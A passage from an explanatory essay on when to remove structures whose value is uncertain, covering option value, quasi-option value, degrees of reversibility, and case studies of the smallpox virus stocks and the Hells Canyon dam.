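According to Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Kreps had by 1992 reinterpreted his theory of preference for flexibility as a model of unforeseen contingencies. A person need not be able to list her possible future preferences, because an observer can infer the list from her choices. Dekel and his co-authors showed that with a richer set of options, the observer can infer essentially only one list. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer fewer options, as a dieter might prefer a menu without cake.

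An owner who keeps a structure chooses the longer menu, since she can still remove it later. Kreps's theory implies that she can consistently value this flexibility without naming a future use, but his conditions don't determine how much she should value it. In the running example, removal gains 10 now or 9 later, and the conditions don't determine whether the flexibility is worth the difference of 1.

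In *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* (2012), the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argue that experience can give a person reason to think that her model is incomplete. She has been surprised before and can see that other people overlook things, so she has reason to expect that she is overlooking something now. In the standard formal models, by contrast, she cannot even believe that there is something she is unaware of.

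They apply this to precaution in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012). Their example is a project with a hidden hazard, and the following figures, which are invented, fit it. An owner can drain a marsh for a gain of 10. She knows of a 10% chance of damage worth 20, so she expects to gain 8. A study would cost 1, and she sees no point in it because no result she can imagine would change her mind. Unknown to her, there is a 30% chance that the marsh shields a town from floods, in which case the possible damage is 400 instead of 20. The true expected value of draining the marsh without a study is

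10 − 0.1 × (0.3 × 400 + 0.7 × 20) = −3.4

Grant and Quiggin compare two versions of the precautionary principle for such cases. The strong version excludes any plan open to unfavorable surprises if there is a secure plan that is not. Under this version, the owner leaves the marsh alone and gets 0. She does not commission the study either, because if it found the hazard, she would have spent 1 for nothing. The modified version allows a plan if it includes a fallback that limits the loss. Under this version, she pays for the study, drains the marsh if the study finds no serious hazard, and otherwise leaves the marsh alone. This is worth 0.7 × 8 − 1 = 4.6 on average.

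The owner cannot do these sums herself, since they include a hazard she has not thought of. Her only reason to adopt one of the rules would be that similar decisions have surprised her before. The strong version can also leave her worse off. If the chance of the hidden hazard were 10% instead of 30%, draining the marsh without a study would gain 4.2 on average, and she would give that up by following the strong version.

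Dominitz and Manski try to include the missing possibilities in the calculation. Besides the states of the world that a decision-maker can list, they add a "residual state" that stands for everything else. They give each state a weight between 0 and 1, which they call its degree of membership. Unlike probabilities, these weights need not add up to 1, so a decision-maker can give the residual state more weight without taking any away from the others.

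By definition, nobody knows how well each action would do in the residual state. Dominitz and Manski ask only for limits on the difference. Suppose removal is better than keeping by a margin *D* over the listed states, after weighting. In the residual state, which has weight *m*, keeping is better than removal by at least *a* and at most *b*. Adding up the weighted values then gives three cases:

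- If *m* × *a* is greater than *D*, keeping is better.
- If *m* × *b* is less than *D*, removal is better.
- If *D* lies between the two, the calculation does not rank them.

In the running example, removal beats keeping the structure for good by 4 on average, so *D* is 4 if the weights on the listed outcomes equal their probabilities. Suppose the residual state has a weight of 0.05. The owner should keep the structure if she can defend the claim that keeping it would be better by more than 80 in every unlisted case. If she can say only that the advantage of keeping it lies between −20 and 300, she cannot rank the options and needs another rule, such as minimax regret.

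This condition is hard to meet because it depends on the least that keeping could gain. The possibility that removal might conceivably cause a disaster raises *b* but not *a*, so it can only leave the owner unable to rank the options. The weight of 0.05 is also hard to justify. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may struggle to choose such a weight, and they plan to study whether decision-makers find the idea useful in practice.

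### What the case for caution has to show

An agent that predicts better should remove more, so these arguments would be too strong if they ruled out all removal however good the forecasts. Among the 1,000 structures above, an agent whose errors have a standard deviation of 4 should remove about three. If it reduces the standard deviation to 1 for every structure, it should remove about 40, which is close to the number actually worth less than 5. A well-informed agent also gains less by waiting because it has less to learn.

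Experience can be evidence against hidden possibilities as well as for them. If 3,000 similar removals have brought no surprises, the true rate of surprises is probably below one in 1,000, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none in 3,000 removals. This assumes that the next removal resembles the earlier ones and that any harm from those would have appeared by now. Grant and Quiggin themselves accept that for familiar decisions with a well-developed theory behind them, a list of possibilities may be complete for practical purposes. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds* (2008), they had already examined when a limited model is good enough for a particular decision.

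A more serious objection is that unknown possibilities can support either keeping something or removing it. An unlabeled drum in a warehouse may contain a valuable chemical, or it may be about to leak. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Grant and Quiggin quote, wrote that the precautionary principle, taken literally, "leads in no direction at all", because every course of action carries some risk, including doing nothing. Grant and Quiggin answer that the principle makes sense only where a secure option exists. But keeping a structure is not always secure. In Dominitz and Manski's climate example, warming may exceed all the forecasts, and the safe options may be aggressive emissions cuts, a large change from current practice.

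People who argue for keeping a structure therefore need some reason to think that surprises after removing it would be worse, on the whole, than surprises after keeping it. Describing a disaster that might follow removal is not enough, because someone else can describe one that might follow from keeping the structure. If a surprise could favor either choice by the same amount, *a* is negative, and Dominitz and Manski's condition for keeping cannot hold.

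One possible reason is a record of surprises in similar cases. Nearly all the yeast deletions affected growth in some condition, so a biologist has good grounds to expect hidden functions in another yeast gene that looks useless. The yeast results are little evidence about the value of old files on a disk.

The other reason is that removal is irreversible. An owner can often still remove a structure that proves dangerous, but cannot bring back one that would have proved useful. Suppose half of all surprises would make keeping the structure better than removing it by 80, and half would make it worse by 80. If the owner could not respond, the gains and losses would cancel out. If she would notice the danger after losing only 10 and could then remove the structure, keeping it would be better by (80 − 10) / 2 = 35 on average when a surprise occurs.

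Even then, keeping may not be the better choice. If removal is ahead by 4 on everything she can list, keeping comes out ahead on these averages only if she gives surprises a weight of more than 4/35, or about 11%. The owner of the leaking drum may not have this advantage at all, because the chemical could already be in the groundwater by the time she notices the leak.

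## How far removal can be undone

An owner who could restore a structure whenever she liked would not need to know much about it before removing it, because she could put it back if trouble came. Few removals are that easy to undo, but few are completely final, so she needs a way to judge how far she could reverse a particular one.

### What the ability to restore is worth

Like Fisher and Krutilla, Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, sets aside the trivial sense in which every loss is irreversible because time runs in only one direction. He suggests that reversibility may be a matter of degree, and that the useful question is what it would cost to restore the earlier state. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel, 2017), written for the effective altruism movement, defines a decision's reversibility as 1 divided by the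 direct cost of restoring the earlier state. For a national park that developers have built on, that cost would include demolishing the buildings, replanting trees and bringing in animals, but not the taxes that the closed businesses would have paid. If restoration is impossible, the cost is infinite and the reversibility is zero.

The direct cost of restoration is a good starting measure, but it doesn't reflect that restoration may take years, bring back only part of what was there, or fail. Sometimes people cannot agree on whether it has worked. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, notes that outsiders may never know whether someone's efforts to repair a loss were enough.

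In the running example, removing the structure gains 10 now, and there is a 10% chance that it would later have been worth 60. Suppose the owner removes it and later needs it. If she can restore it immediately, completely and with certainty for 20, she gains 60 − 20 = 40. There is a 10% chance that she will need to, so the ability to restore the structure adds 0.1 × 40 = 4 to the value of removing it today.

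Suppose that the delay loses her 10 of the 60, that the restored structure is worth another 10 less than the original, and that one attempt in four fails. An attempt then gains 0.75 × 40 − 20 = 10 on average, so the ability to restore adds only 1. If half of all attempts fail, the average gain is 0.5 × 40 − 20 = 0, and she has no reason to try. The removal is then irreversible in practice, even though restoration would work half the time.

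Irreversibility is a reason for caution only when the loss is large enough to matter. Sunstein's example is a wisdom tooth, which few people miss even though its removal is permanent.

### Lost flexibility and the loss of something unique

Sunstein argues that people who call a loss irreversible may mean either of two things. One is a loss of flexibility, which economists measure by option value. The other, which comes from environmental ethics, is the loss of something unique. When people mourn the loss of a species of elephant, they mean that it has no real substitute and that no sum of money would be the same kind of thing. Sunstein does not claim that unique things are infinitely valuable. People will pay only a limited amount to see their friends, but they do not regard a friend as equivalent to that amount of money.

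The two ideas can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose a city wants to scrap an old pumping station of a standard design. Any engineering firm could build another, but it would take six years. If the city might need the station in a flood before then, scrapping it could greatly reduce the city's flexibility, though nothing unique would be lost. Suppose the city also owns a poet's manuscript, and scholars have photographed and studied every page. Burning it would hardly reduce flexibility, because there is little more to learn from it, but nobody could replace the pages on which the poet wrote. Losing a rare species that biologists have barely studied would be serious in both senses.

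What counts as restoring a structure also depends on why someone valued it. An artificial channel may carry as much water as the wild river it replaced. A farmer who only wanted the water has then lost nothing, but the channel does not restore the river for someone who valued its natural history.

Flexibility is easier to use in a decision than uniqueness, because an owner can often estimate what flexibility is worth. Sunstein admits that uniqueness does not determine how much anyone should pay. It also doesn't help when both choices threaten something unique, as when a dam would drown one valley but save an old town in another.

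### Ways to make removal easier to undo

An owner can often make a removal easier to undo by preparing for it, for example by switching the structure off before deleting it. An engineer who thinks a file is useless can block every program from opening it and leave it on the disk for a year. If something breaks, she can lift the block in minutes. This works well for files, which do not change while nobody uses them, but switching a structure off does not always keep it in working order. A pump that stands idle for a year may seize up, and the mechanic who knew how to start it may have found another job.

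Another precaution is to remove only a part at first. A landowner who wants to clear 100 hectares of woodland can clear five and watch the streams. Schubert and Garfinkel recommend such small-scale tests and argue that the harder a decision is to reverse, the more research and testing it deserves. But the other 95 hectares may not behave like the first five. Birds from the cleared patch can move into the remaining trees, and the streams may run normally until half the woodland has gone. Like the paired genes of the minimal bacterium, the first few hectares may seem dispensable only because the rest can serve the same function. A small trial does not preserve whatever depends on the size of the whole, so the landowner should stop and check again while enough trees remain to reseed the gaps.

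Keeping a copy works best when the thing removed consists of information. A second copy of a file is as good as the first, but a stored genome is a much poorer substitute for a species. It lacks a habitat, a living mother or egg in which an animal could develop, and everything animals learn from one another. Young whooping cranes learn their migration route by following older birds, so cranes bred from stored DNA, with no older birds to follow, would not know the route.

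A small living remainder, such as a herd in a zoo, preserves more. The animals can still teach their young, and the keepers can start breeding from them at once. But somebody has to feed them every year, one fire or infection could kill them all, and small herds lose genetic variety over time. A remainder also can't replace the whole population's effects on its habitat, such as the dams that wild beavers build across rivers.

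If the owner cares only about what a structure does, a written record may be enough to build a substitute. A town that fills in a pond might record that cattle drank from it and that the fire brigade used its water, so that a later council can provide a trough and a hydrant. But people can record only the functions they have noticed. If the pond also kept nearby cellars dry by taking in storm water, without anyone noticing, that function will be missing from the record. Such unknown functions are the main reason to hesitate before removing something.

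Finally, somebody may guarantee restoration for a set period. A builder who takes down an old flood wall might agree to store the stones and rebuild the wall on request for five years. This protects only against needs that appear within that period. If the wall matters in a flood that has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of that flood coming within the five years is only about 10%. Rebuilding the wall afterwards would not undo the flood's damage, and the guarantee may be worthless if the builder goes bankrupt.

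### The last stocks of smallpox virus

Governments have faced many of these questions in deciding what to do with the variola virus, which causes smallpox. The disease killed up to 30% of the people who caught it. In the twentieth century alone it killed an estimated 300 million (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). After a worldwide vaccination campaign, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the disease was officially eradicated by 1980.

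After smallpox disappeared from nature, laboratories still had samples of the virus. The World Health Assembly, the decision-making body of the World Health Organization (WHO), had these brought together at two sites, according to the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024). The small amount of virus that remains is kept in freezers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk.

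In 1986, a WHO expert committee recommended destroying this remainder too. WHO first planned to do so in 1993, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*. In 1996, the Assembly set a date of June 30, 1999. A month before that date, it allowed the laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001). In 2002, it extended the permission again. In 2011, the Assembly reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed once the crucial research was finished, but its members still could not agree on a date.

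People who want to keep the virus argue mainly that researchers need it to develop drugs. Scientists can do much of the work with related viruses, but the National Academies conclude that these cannot fully replace variola. For example, the US drug regulator asked for tests of the antiviral tecovirimat against a wider range of variola strains, in case some are resistant. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that most members of its advisory committee still considered live virus necessary for antiviral research. The committee also wanted a second drug that works differently from tecovirimat. That request looks more reasonable now that doctors have seen resistance to tecovirimat in a few patients with mpox, a related disease.

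Opponents reply that the research has largely served its purpose. Scientists have sequenced the virus, and manufacturers make smallpox vaccines from vaccinia, a different virus. Asher cites a 2010 review for WHO that concluded the stocks serve no essential public health purpose. In 2019, most of the advisory committee saw no need for live variola in vaccine research beyond the studies the committee had already approved, but members disagreed about whether diagnostic tests required it. The People's Health Movement, a network of health campaigners, argued in its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* that the number of research projects was rising when it should have been falling towards zero after a major review in 2011.

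The evidence on drugs gives some support to both sides. The main animal studies behind the approval of tecovirimat used monkeypox and rabbitpox viruses, so a smallpox drug can be developed mostly without the smallpox virus, variola. But a drug that works against related viruses could still fail against some strains of variola, and only tests on variola can show whether it does. The opponents have a stronger case when they complain that the research has no obvious end. By 2023, the advisory committee was again listing new vaccines among the purposes for which live virus was essential.

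Destroying the laboratory stocks of smallpox virus and keeping them both carry an irreversible risk. If the laboratories destroy the virus, researchers may later need it. If they keep it, it may escape and kill people in a population that no longer receives routine smallpox vaccinations. The possible loss from destruction seems smaller, because patients in a new outbreak would supply fresh samples. Researchers would mainly lose the chance to prepare before an outbreak.

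The longer the virus is kept, the greater the chance that it will escape at some point. If the chance were one in 1,000 each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be about 0.5% over five years and 5% over fifty. Keeping the virus for five more years is therefore easier to justify than keeping it permanently, but ten five-year extensions carry the same risk as one fifty-year extension. Economists have formal models for choices in which either option could cause irreversible losses, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of escape to use in them.

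### Whether destruction would be final

In 2016, WHO's advisory committee learned that researchers had used synthetic DNA to make horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, variola. This made it much harder to defend the assumption that destroying the last variola samples would be the end of the virus. Both sides of the debate over destruction had been able to assume this for years. By 2019, WHO was reporting that synthetic biology had made it possible to create variola itself from published information. Rebuilding a virus can also be quick. WHO notes that a laboratory in one country reconstructed the virus that causes COVID-19 from its genetic sequence before that country had reported a case.

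The horsepox work weakens both the case for destroying the last official vials of smallpox virus and the case against it. Destruction would protect people less, because a hostile group might synthesise the virus afterwards, but it would also be easier to reverse, because researchers could in principle rebuild the virus if they needed it.

These two effects differ in strength because the people who could rebuild the virus face different obstacles. WHO's recommendations prohibit any attempt to produce live variola from DNA, and allow only the two official laboratories to hold more than 20% of its genome. Law-abiding researchers would have to wait for WHO to change these rules, while a criminal group would ignore them. Destruction might therefore be hardest to reverse for the people who would use the virus to develop medicines.

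A rebuilt collection would also be incomplete, because nobody could rebuild a strain that the laboratories had destroyed before sequencing it. The two laboratories' research plans for 2020 to 2023 show that the one in Atlanta was still completing the sequences of 40 samples, and the Russian one was working on 50 of the 88 it had left. Sequencing everything first would preserve the genetic information, but researchers would still have to recreate a live virus before testing a drug on it.

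The CDC followed this order with samples discovered in 2014, when workers in a Maryland laboratory found 16 forgotten vials of freeze-dried material. Six dated from the 1950s and still contained live variola. The CDC sequenced these samples, found one previously unknown strain among them, and then destroyed them in front of witnesses.

The discovery of the vials also suggests that destroying the official stocks might not destroy the virus. Witnesses who confirm that one vial is gone cannot rule out others. Before a vote on destruction in 2014, The Independent reported that tensions over Ukraine were likely to increase suspicions that the United States or Russia would secretly keep some of the virus. People who want to keep the official stocks can argue that researchers should be ready for an outbreak from a hidden stock. Opponents can answer that forgotten vials show how badly laboratories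 sometimes look after dangerous samples.

In 2024, the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for research on smallpox preparedness and on mpox, and it will review the matter in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. In a 2025 progress report, WHO said that its advisory committee wanted more work on antiviral drugs but as little use of live virus as possible in developing rapid diagnostic tests. Inspectors who examined the Atlanta laboratory in April and May 2026 found nothing that needed immediate correction, but they asked for a plan to deal with some lesser points (WHO, 2026).

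Forty years after the first recommendation to destroy the virus, its retention is still officially temporary. Schubert and Garfinkel point out that if a group keeps getting the chance to make a decision that is hard to reverse, and the probability that it will do so never falls below some minimum above zero, it will almost certainly make that decision eventually. If each review had a 10% chance of ending in destruction, the virus would more likely than not be gone after seven reviews, since a single decision to destroy it would be enough.

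### Signs that a removal is harder to undo than it looks

People are often too confident that they could reverse a decision. Schubert and Garfinkel suggest that people imagine a few ways the future might go and overlook others in which they would want to go back. People considering a step that is hard to reverse have also usually never taken it before, so they know little about how they would reverse it. Schubert and Garfinkel regard this uncertainty as a reason to wait for a better estimate of reversibility.

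One warning sign is a backup that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm can recover its records only if the backup disk is readable, the old software still runs, somebody has the password, a suitable machine is available, and the files are complete. If each of these is 90% likely and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A manager who checks only that the disk is still in the safe may think the chance is close to 100%.

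Sometimes restoration depends on the thing the owner plans to remove. For example, the password for the backup may be stored on the server the firm is about to wipe. Two structures may also be each other's backup, so an owner who removes both cannot restore either.

Know-how can be lost without anyone deciding to remove it, and the loss is harder to spot because the plans may still exist. A foundry that stops casting bells can keep its drawings and molds for decades. But if only two workers knew how to judge when the metal was ready to pour, the foundry may be unable to make a good bell once they retire.

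People may also be unwilling to restore something even when they can. Sunstein discusses a 1989 case in which Stephen Breyer, then a US appeals court judge, considered projects that officials start before properly studying their environmental effects. Breyer thought a later study might come too late, because people are reluctant to tear down what they have already built. An estimate of reversibility should therefore include the chance that whoever is in charge later will refuse to pay for restoration or to admit a mistake.

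The best time to test whether a removal can be undone is while the original still exists. The firm can try to recover its records on a spare machine before it wipes the server, and the foundry can have an apprentice cast a bell while the two workers are still there to correct her. If the trial fails, they lose only the time and money spent on it.

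## Calculating the value of waiting

An owner who cannot easily undo a removal has to weigh what she would lose by waiting against what she might learn. In the running example, removing the structure gains 10 now and 9 later, so waiting loses 1. Calculating the value of learning requires a model with two decision dates. Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) built the first versions, and Michael Hanemann later simplified the model. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) then split the value of waiting into the gain from learning and the gain from merely being able to act later.

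### The two-period model

Traeger writes the owner's choice at the first date as x₁ and at the second as x₂. Each is 0 if she leaves the structure alone and 1 if she removes it. Removal is final, so if x₁ is 1, x₂ must also be 1. θ (theta) is what she does not know at the first date but learns before the second. In the running example, it is whether the structure will prove useful.

Her benefits are u₁(x₁) in the first period and u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second, both in today's terms. E[…] is the probability-weighted average over the possible values of θ, and max{…} is the largest quantity inside the braces.

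If she removes the structure now, she has nothing left to decide later. The value of doing so is

V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)]

which is 10 in the running example. If she leaves the structure alone now, the value depends on what she can do afterwards. Suppose that today is her only chance to remove it. Leaving it alone is then worth

Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)]

where *n* stands for "now or never". In the running example this is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 0 = 6.

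Suppose instead that she can postpone the decision but will learn nothing in the meantime. The value is then

Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max{E[u₂(0, 0, θ)], E[u₂(0, 1, θ)]}

where *p* stands for "postpone". At the second date she would choose between an average of 6 from keeping the structure and a certain 9 from removing it, so Vᵖ(0) is 9.

If she can postpone the decision and will also know θ before she makes it, the value is

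Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max{u₂(0, 0, θ), u₂(0, 1, θ)}]

where *l* stands for "learning". She keeps the structure in the one case in ten where it is worth 60, and removes it for 9 in the other nine. That gives 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 9 = 14.1.

The formulas for postponing with and without learning differ only in the order of the expectation (E) and the maximum (max). Without learning, the owner has to pick one action for all cases, so her expected payoff is the higher of the two actions' average payoffs. If she learns which case holds before choosing, she can pick the best action in each, and her expected payoff is the average of those best payoffs, which is never lower.

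The model makes strong assumptions: the owner learns the whole truth, she learns it without removing anything, and she must remove everything or nothing. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, call the second assumption "very important" and defend it for wild land, where people learn what a species is good for by studying it rather than by clearing its habitat. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, notes that some of the conclusions need modifying if the owner can remove any fraction.

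### When to act now

Three differences between these values are enough for a decision rule:

- Net present value (NPV) = V(1) − Vⁿ(0) = 10 − 6 = 4
- Simple option value (SOV) = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0) = 9 − 6 = 3
- Quasi-option value (QOV) = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0) = 14.1 − 9 = 5.1

An owner who expects to learn should remove the structure now only if V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). Subtracting Vⁿ(0) from both turns V(1) into the net present value. It turns Vˡ(0) into Vˡ(0) − Vⁿ(0), which is the sum of the two option values. The rule is therefore to act now only if

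NPV > QOV + SOV

In the running example, 4 is less than 5.1 + 3 = 8.1, so the owner should wait. Waiting gives her an expected gain of 8.1 − 4 = 4.1 over removing the structure now, which equals 14.1 − 10.

Simple option value belongs in the rule because an owner who waits does not give up the whole net present value. Removing the structure today leaves her better off by 4 than keeping it for ever. If she waited and learned nothing, she could still remove it later and be better off by 3 than if she kept it for ever. Waiting therefore puts only 1 at risk, so learning has to be worth more than 1 to justify waiting, and here it is worth 5.1.

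An owner who follows this rule can expect to lose 1 by waiting in nine cases out of ten, because the structure turns out to be worthless. In the tenth case she gains 50, so her average gain is 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 1 = 4.1. Someone who judged the rule by its most common result would abandon it, and so would a manager who rewarded staff for how often their decisions turned out well.

Under this rule, the decision also depends on how much it would cost to reverse the removal. If the owner could restore the structure perfectly for 20, as in the earlier example, removing it now would be worth 14, almost as much as waiting. If restoration cost less than 19, she should remove the structure now and restore it if she later needed it.

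### How likely a use has to be

The 10% in the running example is only an estimate, so it helps to know how low it would have to be before waiting stopped paying. If *p* is the chance that the structure matters, waiting is worth

60*p* + 9(1 − *p*) = 9 + 51*p*

Removing the structure now is worth 10. The two are equal when 51*p* = 1, so the break-even chance is 1/51, or about 2%. In general,

break-even chance = (gain from removal now − gain from removal later) / (worth if useful − gain from removal later)

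The break-even chance is the cost of the delay divided by what the owner would lose by removing a useful structure at the second date. If the structure might be worth 600 instead of 60, the break-even chance falls to about 0.17%. If a delay cut the gain from removal to 5, it would rise to about 9%, and waiting would be only slightly better than removing the structure now for the owner in the running example.

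An owner who compared removing the structure now with keeping it for ever would use a much higher threshold. She would remove it whenever 60*p* was less than 10, or *p* was below about 17%. If the chance was between 2% and 17%, she would destroy a structure she should have kept for the time being.

The table shows how the values change with the chance that the structure matters. Removing it now is worth 10 in every row.

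| Chance that it matters | NPV | QOV | SOV | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | Remove now |
| 1% | 9.4 | 0.51 | 8.4 | 9.51 | Remove now |
| 5% | 7 | 2.55 | 6 | 11.55 | Wait |
| 10% | 4 | 5.1 | 3 | 14.1 | Wait |
| 30% | −8 | 6.3 | 0 | 24.3 | Wait |
| 100% | −50 | 0 | 0 | 60 | Keep it |

Quasi-option value is zero at both ends of the table, because an agent that is rightly certain of the answer has nothing to learn by waiting. The value is highest, at 7.65, when the chance is 15%. At that point, an owner who expected to learn nothing would be indifferent between keeping the structure and removing it later, so new information would be most useful to her.

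Knowledge therefore weakens the case for waiting, but an agent may need a lot of it. The engineer from earlier starts with a 20% chance that a structure has a function, and she expects any function to show in only one condition out of 50. With the payoffs of the running example, she would need about 125 clean tests before she should remove the structure. Overconfidence near the threshold can also lead an agent to remove a structure too soon. An agent that puts the chance at 1% will remove the structure, but if structures that it rates at 1% turn out to matter 3% of the time, waiting would have been worth 10.53.

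A perfect forecast may add little when waiting would reveal the same thing. If the owner in the running example could learn the answer today, she would keep the structure if it was useful and otherwise remove it for the full 10, which is worth 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10 = 15 on average. Waiting for the answer is worth 14.1. The forecast adds only 0.9 on average, by avoiding the delay in the nine cases out of ten where she removes the structure anyway.

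### The Dixit–Pindyck value

Economists who study business investment met the same problem in another form. A firm that builds a specialised factory usually cannot get its money back, so building the factory is irreversible in the same way as removing a structure. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treated the chance to invest as something like a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price but no duty to do so. In Traeger's notation, their measure of the value of being able to wait is

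DPOV = max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)}

The Dixit–Pindyck value is the value of the best choice for an owner who can wait and learn, minus the value of the best choice for an owner who must decide now or never. In the running example, these are 14.1 and 10, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 4.1.

Quasi-option value is 5.1 because it compares two owners who both leave the structure standing, one who will learn something and one who will not. The owner who learns nothing gets 9. Dixit and Pindyck instead compare the owner who will learn with one who cannot wait and would take the 10 today. The difference between 9 and 10 is again the cost of the delay.

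Fisher argued in 1997 that the two values are formally equivalent. Traeger credits Mensink and Requate with showing in 2005 that they are not. Fisher's proof cancels terms on the assumption that an owner who ignored the prospect of learning would also leave the structure alone at first. In the running example, such an owner would remove it immediately, so the terms do not cancel.

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) compares the two values in an example from Dixit and Pindyck's book. A firm can spend 1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for 200 this year. From next year, the price will be either 100 or 300 permanently, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now has a net present value of 600. Planning to build next year regardless of the price is worth 545. Waiting to see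 the price, and building only if it rises, is worth 773.

The firm should wait, although the factory looks profitable today. The Dixit–Pindyck value is 773 − 600 = 173, and the quasi-option value is 773 − 545 = 227, calculated from unrounded figures. The two values again differ by the cost of the delay, about 55.

The two values are equal when neither removing the structure now nor removing it later without learning is better than keeping it for ever. This is true in the 30% row of the table, where both values are 6.3.

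The Dixit–Pindyck value is easier to use for a decision. If it is positive, the owner should wait, and if it is zero, she can go by the sign of the net present value. The 2015 paper adds that this value corresponds to the "time value" of an option, a standard quantity in finance for which analysts already have well-developed methods. Quasi-option value corresponds to a much rarer kind of contract, and the paper concludes that it is of limited use in applied work.

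Traeger agrees that the Dixit–Pindyck value gives the more straightforward rule, but thinks that quasi-option value and simple option value together reveal more about the trade-off. This seems right, because an owner who knows only that waiting is better by 4.1 cannot tell whether she should still wait if the research she is counting on loses its funding. If she knows that learning is worth 5.1 and that delay alone reduces the value by 1, she can see that without the research she should remove the structure today.

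### The dam in Hells Canyon

Two years before Arrow and Fisher's paper, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future applied related ideas to a proposal by power companies to dam Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America. The Supreme Court had directed the Federal Power Commission, which licensed such projects, to consider the effect on the landscape explicitly. Krutilla testified about the canyon's value at the Commission's hearings.

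*Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon* (Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) compared damming the canyon with leaving it as it was. By the usual method, the dam had an average annual benefit of $2.9 million. Krutilla and Cicchetti estimated the yearly value of the canyon's fishing, hunting and other recreation at $895,000, less than a third as much. They argued that this comparison was misleading because the dam's benefits would shrink over time and the canyon's would grow.

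The dam was useful because it would save the cost of producing the same electricity another way. Technical progress had cut the cost of power from fuel-burning plants by about 4.5% a year over the previous two decades, but the usual method assumed that this cost would stay at its level in the year the dam was built. Correcting for this lowered the dam's total benefits by only 5 to 10%. But the dam was only slightly cheaper than the alternative plants, so the correction halved its net value. Similarly, if a dam produces power for 90 that would otherwise cost 100, a 5% fall in the cost of the alternative halves the dam's advantage.

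On Krutilla and Cicchetti's preferred assumptions, including a discount rate of 9%, the dam had a present value of $13.8 million. They then asked how large the canyon's benefits would have to be in the first year to match this. They assumed that the amount people would pay for a visit would grow by 5% a year, and that the number of visits would at first grow by 10% a year, until the canyon reached its capacity after 20 years. Each dollar of benefit in the first year then led to a stream of benefits with a present value of about $172. Dividing $13.8 million by this figure gave a threshold of $80,122. Their estimate of the first year's benefits was $895,000, about eleven times as high.

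They also calculated the threshold for 26 other combinations of discount rates and growth rates. It ranged from about $40,000 to $147,000, so preserving the canyon was worth more than the dam in every case. But all the combinations assumed that the value of recreation would grow rapidly. If it had stayed at $895,000 a year forever, it would have been worth only $9.9 million at a discount rate of 9%, less than the dam. Steady growth of a little over 2.5% a year, far below the rates Krutilla and Cicchetti used, would have been enough to make preservation worth more.

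Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) set out the theory behind the Hells Canyon study in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*. They showed that irreversibility can be a reason for restraint even without uncertainty. If planners can foresee that they will soon want to undo a development, they should often refrain from it, even when its current benefits exceed its costs. The case for the dam in Hells Canyon would only weaken over time, so Fisher and his colleagues concluded that the power companies should build it "immediately, if at all".

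The study did not calculate quasi-option value, because nobody in its model learns anything. It used expected values for the cost of power and the demand for recreation, and varied them only to see whether the conclusion would change. To estimate quasi-option value, the economists would have needed a set of possible futures with probabilities, a date by which planners would know more, and the best decision in each future. Krutilla and Cicchetti listed option value among the losses they had not evaluated.

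Fisher and colleagues could reject the dam without calculating quasi-option value. The dam's net present value was already negative once they counted the loss of the canyon, and neither quasi-option value nor simple option value can be less than zero. Adding them could only have strengthened the case against building now. Fisher and colleagues did point out, though, that planners could revise a decision against the dam if, for example, energy costs stopped falling, which is the possibility behind quasi-option value.

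### Later estimates

Fisher and Hanemann later worked out an example that does include learning, using partly invented figures for a wild Mexican relative of corn. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving the plant's habitat would lead to a useful new crop, with a benefit of up to $6.8 billion a year. The expected future benefit was $0.76 billion for preserving the land and $3.11 billion for developing it. Quasi-option value was $0.33 billion.

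In this model, planners who wait can still develop the land in the second period and obtain the $2.35 billion by which development's future benefits exceed those of permanent preservation. This sum, the simple option value, would count in favor of development if the only alternative were permanent preservation, but it cancels out of the choice between developing now and waiting. Development should go ahead at once only if its first-period benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $0.33 billion.

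Few researchers have estimated quasi-option value for real environmental decisions, and their results vary. The OECD's chapter on quasi-option value describes a study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation. But uncertainty mattered much less than the forest's benefits to the rest of the world and its growing value as forests became scarcer. At Hells Canyon, the growth in the value of recreation was also enough to decide the matter. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the compensation people wanted for committing now instead of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The sample is small, and survey answers about such an unfamiliar trade-off may not be very reliable.

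### Common mistakes

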